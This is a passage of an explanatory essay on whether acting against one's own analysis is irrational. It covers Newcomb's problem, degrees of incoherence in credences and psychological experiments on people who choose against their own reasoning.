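| **You take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who take one box will find the million 99 per cent of the time, and people who take both will find it 1 per cent of the time. Their average winnings are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

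The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good. One-boxers do better on average if his accuracy is anything above 50.05 per cent.

The argument for taking both boxes ignores these averages:

1. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing you do now can change that.
2. If it is there, taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.
3. If it isn't there, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing.
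4. So, either way, you will be $1,000 richer if you take both.

Philosophers call this a dominance argument, because one option beats the other whatever the situation turns out to be. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) quotes a version by James Joyce that makes the argument very hard to resist. A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and holds out a thousand-dollar bill. He says that on Friday he paid a million dollars into your account if he thought you would refuse the bill. Your choice now can't change whether he made that deposit, so taking the bill leaves you a thousand dollars better off either way.

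Evidential decision theorists say you should take one box, because they judge an option by what you could expect to have, given that you chose it. Causal decision theorists say you should take both, because they judge an option by what it would bring about. Each side can do the other's calculation, but they disagree about which one should guide the choice.

### Why the two-boxers aren't rich

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers as a two-boxer that he never had the chance of a million, because the box was already empty when he chose. He says he isn't rich because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had concluded in 1978 that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the irrationality he predicts, then irrational people will be rich.

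Lewis asks whether one-boxers have to accept at least this moral, since it seems that a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people whatever rationality turns out to be. He regretfully concludes that they don't. Suppose the predictor announces that he will now leave a million dollars for anybody he predicts will choose irrationally by the one-boxers' own standard. If that means taking one box, then people who take one box can expect a million, which makes taking one box rational by that standard. If it means taking both, then taking both becomes rational for the same reason. If the two choices are equally good, neither is irrational, so he never leaves the million. But then taking both is better by $1,000, so the choices are not equally good.

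The predictor therefore cannot carry out his new policy. One-boxers can never knowingly face someone who richly rewards what they consider irrational, so they needn't accept the excuse Lewis makes for himself. He calls the result a standoff. *Richness and rationality* also argues that the question about riches does not settle the dispute.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has two game-show contestants argue about whether it is fair to compare their winnings. Erica took one box and won a million dollars, while Chloe took both and won $1,000. Chloe complains that Erica had more money in front of her. She also reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Erica could see no million in hers, but another contestant, Fred, could see a million in one of his, took only that box and left $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that Fred made a mistake, although he ended up richer than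 she did. She replies that she and Fred had different evidence, so they weren't facing the same choice.

Chloe's complaint is easier to assess with four averages instead of two. With a predictor who is 99 per cent accurate, they are:

| | In a one-boxer's long run, where the million is there 99% of the time | In a two-boxer's long run, where it is there 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $990,000 | $10,000 |
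| **Take both** | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Erica compares her $990,000 with Chloe's $11,000. Chloe thinks we should only compare people who had the same opportunities, so she compares figures within a column, where taking both always yields $1,000 more.

Erica then raises a difficulty. Suppose there are two doors, one black and one white, and a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time has put $100 behind the door he thinks you won't choose. People who settle on black win $20 on average, but would have won $80 by opening the white door. The same is true of people who settle on white, with the doors swapped. By Chloe's standard, both choices are irrational. Anyone who used that standard for her analysis would think the other door better once she had settled on one, so she would act against her analysis whatever she did, which seems to be more a fault in the analysis than in her.

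Chloe tries judging methods of choosing, such as picking each door half the time, instead of single choices. But if the predictor can foresee which door she will pick, this method also earns only $20 on average. In the end, Gallow has her adopt a new causal theory, on which the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, rather than how much they have.

### Theories that put success first

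Greene does not think evidential decision theorists can claim victory either. When both boxes are transparent and the predictor is still accurate, they take both, as causal reasoners do, and tend to find only $1,000. The people who get rich are those who would leave the visible $1,000 behind.

Greene compares decision theorists to scientists testing a drug, who have to choose which variable to change. If we change what people do and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If we change the theory people use to decide and let the predictor respond, people with a one-boxing theory earn far more. If Greene is right, much of the dispute is about whether to test acts or theories.

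Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, defends what he calls practical reliabilism, the general view that rational decisions are those that reliably produce whatever is of value, given the agent's beliefs. To compare two ways of deciding, we imagine the same person in the world she believes she is in and change only how she decides. This excludes the effects of talent and false beliefs, and requiring reliability excludes luck. Because Greene judges ways of deciding by what they tend to produce, rather than a single choice by how it turned out, the man who lost the roulette gamble was rational on his view.

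He also explains why anyone should be rational. Imagine a friend who agrees that a certain bet has the highest expected utility but asks why he should make it. A good reply is that choosing this way is an effective means of winning money, as long as the game is as the friend believes it to be. It would be odd to reply that he would otherwise be incoherent. Greene says the same of the rule that people should intend the means to their ends, and thinks that this kind of coherence matters because it works. If we treat the enkratic requirement similarly, doing what you believe you ought to do is a good rule when your conclusions are a good guide to what serves your goals, but it may not be if they usually mislead you.

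One objection to Greene's view is that it implies that someone who can see $1 million in one box and $1,000 in the other should leave the $1,000. Greene reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls people who think so "insane". He answers that we should care less about which reasoning seems proper and more about what it achieves. His view is close to Gauthier's early one, and has the same difficulty with threats that would be disastrous to carry out or to ignore. Greene also considers the worry that a demon could choose to punish any way of deciding, so that no theory does best everywhere. He argues that his procedure can deal with this. Judging people by the world they believe they are in does help when they know nothing about the demon, but a demon who announces his policy is a harder case.

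Some internet writers express a similar idea with the slogan that rationality is winning. In *Rationally Irrational*, a forum discussion, one commenter recalls that the phrase caught on as a reply to people who thought being rational meant overanalysing everything and doing stupid things for superficially logical reasons. Newcomb's problem often came up. Other commenters explain that winning means achieving your goals, which may include keeping your friends, so it can be rational to let someone else win an argument.

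Panchekha, in *Rational Rationality*, objects that the slogan fails when several people are involved. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Two rational players may therefore both do badly. This is a good objection if "winning" means getting a good result, but a weaker one if "winning" means doing better than you would have done by deciding differently, since each player still gains by betraying the other.

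*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a blog post, mentions a common complaint that it is easy to argue for taking one box but hard to find a coherent theory that implies it without absurd results elsewhere. Functional decision theory is one attempt at such a theory. It belongs to a family of theories whose rule, according to *Newcomb's Problem*, is to decide as though you were choosing the output of your own decision procedure. Two calculators of the same model will show the same answer to a sum, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor who has worked out what your procedure will produce will have left the million if the output is "one box". People who accept functional decision theory can therefore take one box and follow their own analysis.

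### Taking one box against one's own analysis

Suppose Chloe accepts the dominance argument, judges that, all things considered, taking both boxes is better, and then takes only the opaque one. She finds a million dollars in it.

If her analysis was right, she has given up $1,000. The million was already in the box when she chose, so she would now have $1,001,000 if she had done what she thought best. Davidson and Broome would find the usual conflict between her judgment and her act or intention. Lewis could agree that people like her tend to be rich, but he would point out that her lapse did not put the million in the box.

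If the one-boxers are right, her analysis was mistaken and she resembles Emily. We would then want to know what moved her. Perhaps she couldn't forget that nearly everyone who takes one box becomes a millionaire. One-boxers think this is an excellent reason to take one box, and Arpaly could say she responded to it without endorsing it. But if the studio lights merely flustered her, she was lucky, as Dana was with her horoscope.

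Greene's test applies to how Chloe actually decides. The predictor was forecasting what she would do, and the theory she would defend afterwards made no difference to him. If she regularly argues for two boxes but takes one, then whatever produces her choices earns her a lot of money, and someone who puts success first could approve of it while rejecting her analysis.

Chloe can't turn this into a plan, though. After the prediction, she has nothing to gain, on her own view, by leaving the $1,000 behind. Before it, she would have had good reason to make herself a one-boxer if she could, as even a causal decision theorist can accept. She would then be in much the same position as someone trying to win Kavka's million by intending to drink the toxin.

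Real cases like hers may be rarer than they seem. With a million dollars at stake, a person might find no flaw in the dominance argument but still suspect that it has one. If she takes one box for that reason, she is probably doing what she thinks best, all things considered. Lewis remarks that someone still deliberating may be unsure which standard of rationality she will follow. She has no final verdict to act against until she settles that.

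## Whether rationality comes in degrees

Someone might object that rationality isn't all or nothing. This could mean that there are verdicts between "rational" and "irrational", that Nora can be rational in one respect and irrational in another, or that some irrational acts are more irrational than others. Each claim needs its own argument, and not all of them make the verdict on Nora milder.

### Between "rational" and "irrational"

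Pogge (2008) thinks it can be rational to do something without being irrational not to do it. A man dressing for an important interview may own two suitable ties. It is rational to wear either, so he isn't irrational to leave one in the drawer. But if he chooses none of the rational options, Pogge thinks we can say that he acts irrationally.

The ties show that several options can be rational at once, but not that anything lies between rational and irrational. They also don't help Nora, because if she had thought surgery and physiotherapy equally good, she could have booked either one without going against her analysis.

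Cassam describes something closer to a middle verdict in *Predictably Irrational?*. A poor logician who produces a fallacious argument is open to rational criticism, but Cassam would not call him irrational. He says the same of Karen, who believes because of some test results that she has a gift for science and music, and goes on believing it after learning that she received the wrong results. She doesn't judge that she has a good reason to give up the belief, so she isn't going against her own reason. By contrast, someone who fears the spider in his bathtub while knowing that he has no reason to fear it is irrational.

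Kahneman is similarly uneasy about the word. He writes that he often cringes when people say his work with Amos Tversky showed that human choices are irrational. He thinks it showed only that people do not fit the "rational agent model" of economics, whose imaginary agents always choose well. Someone can fall short of that without being irrational.

This middle verdict suits Nora's careless reading of the leaflet but not her booking. In booking, she is like the man with the spider, because her intention doesn't match the conclusion she has reached.

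The philosopher Han Li suggests that for rationality, "sometimes good enough is good enough." This allows a different middle verdict, that a belief can be rational without being the most rational one. Siscoe describes and rejects this view in *Rational Supererogation and Epistemic Permissivism*. Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson, for example, have the same evidence, but only Holmes sees what it shows. Holmes's belief is the most rational one, but it seems harsh to call Watson's irrational.

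Some philosophers, including Michael Slote, say the same about choices, which might help defend Nora's. Suppose she thinks that physiotherapy is better, but that surgery is good enough and she may choose either. If she intentionally chooses surgery, she meets Davidson's definition of akrasia, because she judges physiotherapy better. But she doesn't break Broome's rule, because she doesn't believe that she ought to have physiotherapy. If Slote is right, her choice may be rationally permissible, and the claim that akrasia is always irrational is then easier to defend for people who act against what they believe they ought to do than for people who only act against what they judge better.

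### Failing in one respect

McIntyre's 2006 paper is about weakness of will in Holton's sense, which involves giving up a resolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McIntyre thinks this always involves a procedural defect, because a technique the person used to manage herself has failed. But she denies that it is always irrational. Practical rationality has several aims, and failing at one of them does not automatically justify a word as severe as "irrational". When the man who resolved to go without water for two days finally drinks, his self-management has failed, but keeping the resolution would have been far worse.

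Suppose Nora did resolve to have physiotherapy and then booked surgery. Her technique has failed whether she still thinks physiotherapy is best or has talked herself out of it. McIntyre prefers the first kind of lapse, and writes that avoiding rationalisation under strong temptation "can constitute a modest accomplishment".

One reason to agree with her is that a clear-headed Nora still knows why she should cancel and can ring back in the morning to do it, whereas a Nora who changed her mind no longer thinks she should. But this comparison assumes that she changed her mind for a bad reason. If the receptionist's questions reminded her of something she had left out, she may have been reasoning upstream, as Hinchman recommends.

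Tamar Schapiro would resist treating Nora's lapse as a low score on one component of rationality. On her view, a weak-willed person has abandoned what Schapiro calls "your post as deliberator" and let inclination take over, rather than made a mistake in deliberating. That sounds more like an all-or-nothing failure than a matter of degree, though it still matters how long the lapse lasts and what happens during it.

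McIntyre's argument is convincing if we use "irrational" as an overall verdict, but it doesn't remove the procedural defect. A defender of the traditional view could accept everything she says about the thirsty man and still say he was irrational in one respect.

### Measuring incoherence

Philosophers have worked out degrees of irrationality most fully for credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Coherent credences obey the rules of probability, so confidence in a claim and confidence in its negation must add up to 1. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, points out that the standard framework only sorts credences into coherent and incoherent. In a review of her later book, Field (2021) notes that ideal rationality also demands certainty in logical truths, which is beyond most of us. So nearly everyone counts as incoherent, no matter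 how far their credences are from being coherent.

In 1996, Lyle Zynda compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No machinist can make a perfect cylinder, but some parts come closer than others, and we can use the specification to judge which. To apply this to beliefs, we need a way to measure how close they come to coherence. Improbable Research's *Measuring a person's incoherence* (2015) describes work in which Liam Kofi Bright discusses measures that would give a precise sense to the idea that people can break the rules of probability "more or less severely".

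Suppose Ruth has confidence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't, while Max has confidence 0.9 in each. One way to measure how incoherent each of them is uses the amount of money they are bound to lose. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents to Ruth, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry is worth 50 cents. If she buys both at those prices, she spends $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses 10 cents whatever the weather. Max spends $1.80 and loses 80 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. We have to use the same payout for both people, because Ruth would lose $10 on $100 tickets without being any more incoherent.

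Another way is to ask how far their numbers are from coherent ones. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) defines a measure of this sort, which is zero only when the credences are coherent. The nearest coherent pair to Ruth's takes 0.05 off each number, and the nearest to Max's takes off 0.4. By the ordinary formula for distance:

Ruth: √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07

Max: √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57

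| | Ruth | Max |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence in rain and in no rain** | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| **Guaranteed loss on $1 tickets** | $0.10 | $0.80 |
| **Nearest coherent pair** | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| **Distance to that pair** | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| **Distance squared** | 0.005 | 0.32 |

Max is eight times as incoherent as Ruth by both the betting loss and the distance. But *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) uses the square of the distance, one of the most popular choices, which makes him 64 times as incoherent. So we can't say how many times more irrational he is until we choose a measure.

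Sometimes even which of two people counts as less coherent depends on the measure. Imagine a third person with confidence 0.8 that tomorrow will be warm, 0.7 that it will be rainy and 0.3 that it will be both. These numbers imply that the probability that it will be warm or rainy is 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.2, which is impossible. If he buys $1 tickets on "warm" and "rainy" and sells one on "both", he loses at least 20 cents, and his distance from coherence is about 0.115. Somebody with confidence 0.6 in rain and 0.57 in no rain is bound to lose only 17 cents, but her distance is larger, at about 0.120.

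We also need a reason to think that less incoherence is better. Staffel (2020), in *Unsettled thoughts*, argues that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding our actions. Ruth's case shows how this works for accuracy. Score a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and penalise her by the square of each gap between her confidence and the score:

| | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
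|---|---|---|
| **Ruth now (0.6 and 0.5)** | 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.410 | 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.610 |
| **Ruth at the nearest coherent pair (0.55 and 0.45)** | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

She would do better by 0.005 in either case, and Max by 0.32. These amounts are exactly their squared distances. On this way of scoring, the squared distance is the accuracy a person gives up whatever happens.

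The guarantee does not cover every way of becoming coherent. If Ruth switched to 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain, she would be perfectly coherent and safe from Dutch books, but she would leave her umbrella at home, and her penalty would be 1.62 if it rained. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek thinks the practical half of Staffel's case needs adjusting, and Ruth's example shows why that matters. How easily a bookmaker could exploit someone's credences is not a good measure of how well those credences guide her choices.

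### The gap between an analysis and an act

None of this applies neatly to Nora. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality says that there is no obvious way to make someone lose money just because she is akratic. Nora believes that physiotherapy is best and intends to have surgery, but no pair of tickets would guarantee her a loss as a result. Distance is just as hard to apply, because her judgment and her booking aren't on a common scale, as Ruth's two numbers are.

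A natural substitute is the expected utility that Nora gives up by her own estimate. Suppose she rates physiotherapy at 70 and surgery at 62, after weighing the chances of each going well or badly. If she books surgery, she gives up 8 points. If she had rated surgery at 20, she would give up 50, and booking it does seem more irrational in that case. The measure is zero if she follows her analysis or thinks the options are tied. It is also low for Kauppinen's Anna, who knowingly chooses seven minutes of mild pain over five, and this is sensible because she does not seem very foolish.

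But we can't judge how serious a loss of 8 points is without knowing how large a point is. We could divide the loss by the difference between her best and worst options. With only two options, choosing the worse one always gives up 100 per cent of that difference. If she then remembered she could also do nothing, and rated that at 30, her loss would fall to 8 out of 40, or 20 per cent. It is hard to believe that remembering a bad option she would never choose makes her booking one-fifth as irrational.

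The measure also reflects the stakes rather than the clarity of the conflict. Austin's second helping of ice cream does almost no harm, but he might be perfectly clear that he shouldn't take it. A smoker may think that each cigarette does her very little harm, so each of her 7,300 lapses a year would count as trivial, although the year as a whole would not. The measure also leaves out how settled the judgment is. Nora might reach the same 70 and 62 after a glance at the leaflet or after a month of talking to specialists, and going against the longer analysis seems worse.

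Some analyses aren't about expected utility. A woman may believe she ought to keep a promise even though breaking it would do more good. If she breaks it against her judgment, she gives up no utility by her own estimate and may gain some.

Mistaken analyses cause the most serious difficulty. The more Emily overrated a career in chemistry, the more she gave up by her own estimate when she left, so a worse mistake would make her leaving look more irrational. Cecile chose an hour of agony because it fell on a Tuesday, yet she gave up nothing by her own estimate. Using the values that their evidence supports would give more sensible results for both women, but it would no longer measure the gap between an analysis and an act.

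The loss by one's own estimate still has a narrower use. It measures how much Nora thought was at stake when she ignored her conclusion, which is relevant to how strongly she should criticise herself afterwards.

### Rules and pressures

One could try counting broken rules instead. In *Rational Requirements and the Primacy of Pressure*, Fogal gives a reason to doubt this would work. Suppose someone believes that it is Tuesday and that the shop opens on Tuesdays, but also that it is a public holiday and that the shop shuts on public holidays. She has no view about whether the shop is open now. If there is a rule that people must believe the obvious consequences of their beliefs, she breaks it twice. If there is also a rule against holding those four beliefs together, she has committed three violations. But she seems to have made only one mistake.

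Fogal thinks the trouble lies with rules, which are all-or-nothing. We can rank some rules as more important than others, but he writes that "Rank-ability is not gradability." He proposes that attitudes exert stronger or weaker rational pressure on one another. If Nora believes that physiotherapy would be good for her, that belief puts pressure on her to intend to have it. The strength of the pressure depends partly on how good she thinks physiotherapy would be and how confident she is of that. Her other attitudes may exert opposing pressure or weaken the first pressure, as believing that a friend is a habitual liar weakens the pressure to believe what he says.

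Fogal supports this with a case that John Brunero adapted from Audi. Jack believes that he ought to punish his daughter. He also believes that he lacks sufficient evidence for this, and he knows that he can't get rid of the belief however often he reviews the arguments. So he decides not to punish her. A fully rational person would not have Jack's belief, but given that he is stuck with it, his decision seems a rational way of dealing with it. Under a rule against akrasia, he would count as irrational because his decision conflicts with his belief about what he ought to do, but Fogal can say that Jack's other attitudes outweigh that belief.

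Arpaly can naturally use the idea of pressure to state her claim that Emily was more rational to go than to stay, as long as the attitudes that favoured leaving exerted more pressure than Emily's judgment did. But Fogal leaves open whether an all-things-considered judgment might have a special force that silences competing pressures. If it does, nothing in Nora's attitudes supports the booking once she has made up her mind, and the resulting view is close to Davidson's.

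Even on Fogal's account, the final verdict depends on which way the pressures balance, not simply on how strong they are. In a tug-of-war, the teams can pull with any amount of force, but the rope still moves one way or the other.

Defenders of the traditional view can make a similar reply to everyone who appeals to degrees. A cheque either bounces or it doesn't, whether the account is short by a penny or by a thousand pounds. In the same way, Nora's intention either conflicts with her judgment or it doesn't, however much depends on it. Measures of incoherence are compatible with this reply, because they are zero for coherent credences and positive for all others. Ruth's credences score above zero, so they are still incoherent. Broome could therefore say that akrasia always breaks a requirement, though the breach is often trivial.

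This seems right when the judgment and the intention are both definite, because they then either conflict or do not. But one or both may be indefinite. Nora might lean only slightly towards thinking physiotherapy is better, and might book the surgery while half intending to cancel. It is then unclear whether she has reached a conclusion and formed an intention that could conflict. Worsnip's suggestion that incoherence itself comes in degrees would also complicate the reply.

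### "Tall" or "flat"

Knowing how the word "rational" works might settle some of this. We can say that one person is more rational than another, but that doesn't tell us how rational someone must be to count as rational. Linguists distinguish adjectives like "tall" from those like "flat". What counts as tall depends on whether we are talking about children or basketball players, and there is no greatest possible height. A surface is flat if it has no bumps, and then it can't get any flatter. As *Vagueness and linguistics* explains, once we decide what level of detail matters, "flat" becomes precise but "tall" is still vague.

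In *Rationality as an Absolute Concept*, Sorensen (1991) argues that "rational" is like "flat" and "clean". Cleanliness is the absence of dirt, and he thinks rationality is the absence of irrationalities such as bias, circularity, dogmatism and inconsistency.

Siscoe tests this with ordinary sentences. If two pipes are of medium length, we can ask someone to point to "the long one" and expect her to choose the longer. But if two doors are both ajar, it is odd to ask for "the closed one", even if one is nearly shut. Siscoe imagines two students to see which pattern "rational" follows. Tyler and John have had Cs on every maths test and studied equally hard for the latest. Tyler is very confident that he got an A+, and John is very confident that he got an A. In a survey of 20 people, most said that they could not point to the one with "a rational degree of confidence", and only a quarter picked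 one of the two. We can also say "completely rational", just as we can say "completely closed" but not "completely tall". It would be odd to say that John's confidence was completely rational but still somewhat irrational.

Siscoe concludes that a belief is rational only if it is as rational as possible. Watson's belief about the crime would then be either fully rational or irrational, which would rule out Li's middle verdict. But when Siscoe asked 21 other people to point to "the rational one" out of Holmes and Watson, most chose Holmes. Siscoe suggests that "rational" has a separate sense when applied to people, meaning that they reason well, and that in this sense it may work like "tall". This would help explain why one irrational act doesn't make Nora an irrational person.

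The opposite word, "irrational", may be more useful here. *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention* describes another class of adjectives, including "bent", "open" and "striped", which apply to anything that has even a very small amount of the property. If "rational" works like "straight", "irrational" would naturally work like "bent". A pole with one slight kink is bent, but a pole folded in half is much more bent. Nora's booking could then be definitely irrational and also much less irrational than other things people do, so both sides could keep their main claims.

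Siscoe's evidence for this is limited. The two surveys were small, and the tests were about beliefs rather than acts. The conclusion is also severe, since it makes Ruth's credences irrational for adding up to 1.1. Siscoe can reply that people use such words loosely, as when they call a door closed although it is open an inch. Väyrynen (2026), in *High Standards*, argues instead that "rational" sets a demanding standard but not the maximum one, and that a broader range of linguistic evidence undermines the case for the stricter view.

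These accounts could give different verdicts on a trivial lapse. If Austin knowingly goes against his judgment over one piece of ice cream, he is strictly irrational on Siscoe's account, as long as the account extends to acts and the lapse is a rational defect at all. On Väyrynen's account, he might still meet the standard. Siscoe also offers the word "justified" to people who find the strict verdict too harsh. In *Belief, Rational and Justified*, Siscoe argues that "rational" and "justified" belong to different semantic categories, so a belief could be justified without being strictly rational.

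Facts about usage can't settle whether acting against a mistaken analysis is a defect. Arpaly and Davidson could agree that "irrational" works like "bent" and still disagree about whether there was a defect in Emily's decision to leave, or only in her belief that she should stay.

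## Experiments on people who choose against their own analysis

Philosophers argue about what the fictional characters Nora, Emily and Huck really judged best. Psychologists and economists can ask real people which option their reasoning favours and then observe what they choose, often with money at stake.

### More beans, worse odds

Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, paid people $1 each time they drew a red jelly bean. People could draw from a small bowl with 1 red bean in 10, or from a large bowl with more red beans but worse odds, such as 7 in 100. Many chose the large bowl, although they said they knew the odds were against them. *Innumeracy and incentives* (Dale, Rudski and colleagues, 2007) reports that 40 per cent preferred the large bowl when it held 7 red beans, and 61 per cent when it held 9.

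These lapses cost people little money. A draw from the small bowl is worth 10 cents on average, so choosing the large bowl costs 3 cents when it holds 7 red beans and 1 cent when it holds 9. People chose against the odds more often when doing so cost them less.

Dale and colleagues suspected that some of these choices were careless mistakes. If so, people should also make mistakes when the larger container has the better odds, which the earlier studies had not tested. They had about 170 students each choose between two virtual urns of marbles 300 times. The students picked the better urn 59 per cent of the time when it was the small one and 75.5 per cent of the time when it was the large one. So the students did favour larger numbers, but they still chose the small urn in about a quarter of the rounds where the large one had both more red marbles and better odds. The earlier studies may therefore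 have overstated the bias. Small payments made the students more accurate overall without reducing their preference for the larger urn.

The wording of the task can also produce the effect. Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi (2012), in *A methodological approach to ratio bias*, studied a version where two lotteries have equal odds expressed in different numbers. The standard text tells people that they may feel a win is less likely in one lottery, even though they know the proportions are identical. With that sentence, 14 of 31 students (45 per cent) answered for themselves that neither lottery was better. Without it, 40 of 46 (87 per cent) did. This does not account for the people who accepted worse odds for a real dollar, but it is a reason for caution about any study that asks people for their gut feelings shortly before they choose.

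### Seeing an error and leaving it alone

Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slower reasoning that can correct it. They have often assumed that someone who notices an intuitive error will correct it. The psychologist Jane Risen disagrees in *Believing What We Do Not Believe* (2016). She discusses superstition, which she says is found even in smart, educated and emotionally stable adults. A man may be certain that touching wood has no effect on his test results and touch it anyway. Risen calls this acquiescence, which means detecting an error but not correcting it.

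In *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition*, Walco and Risen (2016) say that someone acquiesces to an intuition when they have a faulty intuition, acknowledge that it is irrational, and follow it anyway, even when that leaves them worse off. They tested this by asking people what their gut feeling favoured, what "reason (or rational analysis)" favoured, and what they wanted to do.

In one study, participants knew that one of three envelopes held $5 and the others held nothing. They guessed which one held the money and wrote their name on it. The researchers then offered to swap it for both of the others. Swapping wins two times in three, so it is worth about $3.33 on average, while keeping the envelope is worth $1.67. A comparison group chose between one envelope picked at random and the other two, so they had no guess of their own to give up.

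The other studies also had comparison groups or hands in which intuition agreed with the odds. The last column of the table covers only people who had correctly said which option reason favoured.

| Task | What intuition favoured | What the odds favoured | Did the intuition still affect their choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marbles, for $3** | A tray with 10 red in 100 | A tray with 1 red in 9 | Not clearly (190 people, *p* = 0.16) |
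| **Envelopes, for $5** | Keeping their own envelope | Taking the other two | Yes (118 people, *p* = 0.025) |
| **Blackjack, holding 13 against a dealer's 4** | Taking another card | Stopping | Yes (190 people, *p* < 0.001) |

Here *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if intuition had no effect. Walco and Risen called the marble study only suggestive because of its *p*-value.

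The researchers added a study about American football when they published the work in 2017. A team with one attempt left and a short distance to gain can kick the ball away or "go for it". The Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making* reports that the researchers gave 205 people a situation in which kicking felt safer but going for it was more likely to win the game, and told them the chances. Of the 205, 81 felt they should kick but recognised that going for it was the better strategy. More than half of those 81 kicked anyway, which is at least a fifth of the whole group. Across the four studies, between 30 per cent and just over 50 per cent of the people with faulty intuitions acquiesced to them.

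*Moderators of Acquiescing to Intuition* (Gagnon, Banks and Rusconi, 2021) reports acquiescence in four more studies. Some participants acknowledged the rational answer and then went back to their first one.

These people look very much like Nora, but the researchers did not ask quite the question that Davidson's definition requires, which is what is best, all things considered. In the marble study, they asked which tray someone should choose, based only on reason, if she wants to draw a winner. Suppose a woman knows she would be furious with herself if she swapped away the $5. She might think it worth $1.67 to avoid that risk. She would then say that reason favours the two envelopes but keep her own, and she would be doing what she thinks best overall.

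Walco's own explanations allow for this possibility. He suggests that people give in when ignoring their intuition seems worse than ignoring reason. Someone who compares the downsides of each and acts on the result is not akratic. He also thinks people may acquiesce more readily when they can tell themselves that what is true in general doesn't apply to this case. But then they may have changed their minds about this case, as Ainslie suspected people do when a reward is close.

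Probably not every acquiescer had such a story. The blackjack players had little reason to take another card except to improve their chance of winning, and they had just said that it would lower that chance. So these studies make it likely that some people knowingly choose what they think is worse. The 30 to 50 per cent figure is better read as an upper limit on the share who did so in these tasks than as an estimate.

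### When choices break a rule

Economists have studied people whose choices conflict with a general rule. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Suppose a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides your prize. You must choose between options A and B, then between options C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
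| **B** | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| **C** | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| **D** | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. They want the certain million in A, but C and D will both probably leave them with nothing, so there they choose the bigger prize. This breaks the sure-thing principle, under which you should ignore any tickets that pay the same whichever option you choose. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical, so anyone who prefers A should prefer C.

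The statistician Leonard Savage defended the principle, but one of his own preferences once broke it. He reversed that preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), they gave 29 people imaginary choices of this kind and then showed them arguments about what they had chosen. Few revised their choices, and many kept breaking the principle.

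Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a different result. They asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, about six rules before showing them any lotteries. People could have each rule applied to a later choice or make that choice themselves. About 85 per cent chose to have the rule applied. Only about 10 per cent did so for deliberately absurd opposites of these rules, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must take C over A.

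Endorsing a rule did not help people to follow it. They broke rules they had endorsed 30 per cent of the time and other rules 24 per cent of the time, a gap that could easily be chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each endorsed rule beside the choices that broke it. People could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone, and real money depended on what they did. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using a rule called independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle.

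| Rule broken (number of cases) | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict in place | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All six rules, laboratory (468)** | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| **Independence, laboratory (96)** | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| **Independence, online (471)** | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| **Opposite of independence, online (216)** | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The most quoted figure is the 47 per cent in the top row, but a fair comparison with Slovic and Tversky should use the figures for the independence rule. In 63 per cent of the laboratory cases involving that rule, people kept the choices that broke it, whether or not they also dropped the rule. The results of the two studies therefore differ less than they seem to.

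Some of the remaining difference between the studies probably comes from their designs. Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments about a particular decision, including one for breaking the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck presented the rules in the abstract, using coloured circles for lotteries, and gave no arguments for breaking them. They also had people commit to a rule first. They hoped this would stop people from revising merely out of embarrassment in front of an expert, but people may also revise because they are embarrassed to contradict themselves.

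The bottom row of the table shows a more serious problem. Online, people who had endorsed the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit it just as often as people who had endorsed independence. Some people may simply match their choices to whatever rule is on the screen.

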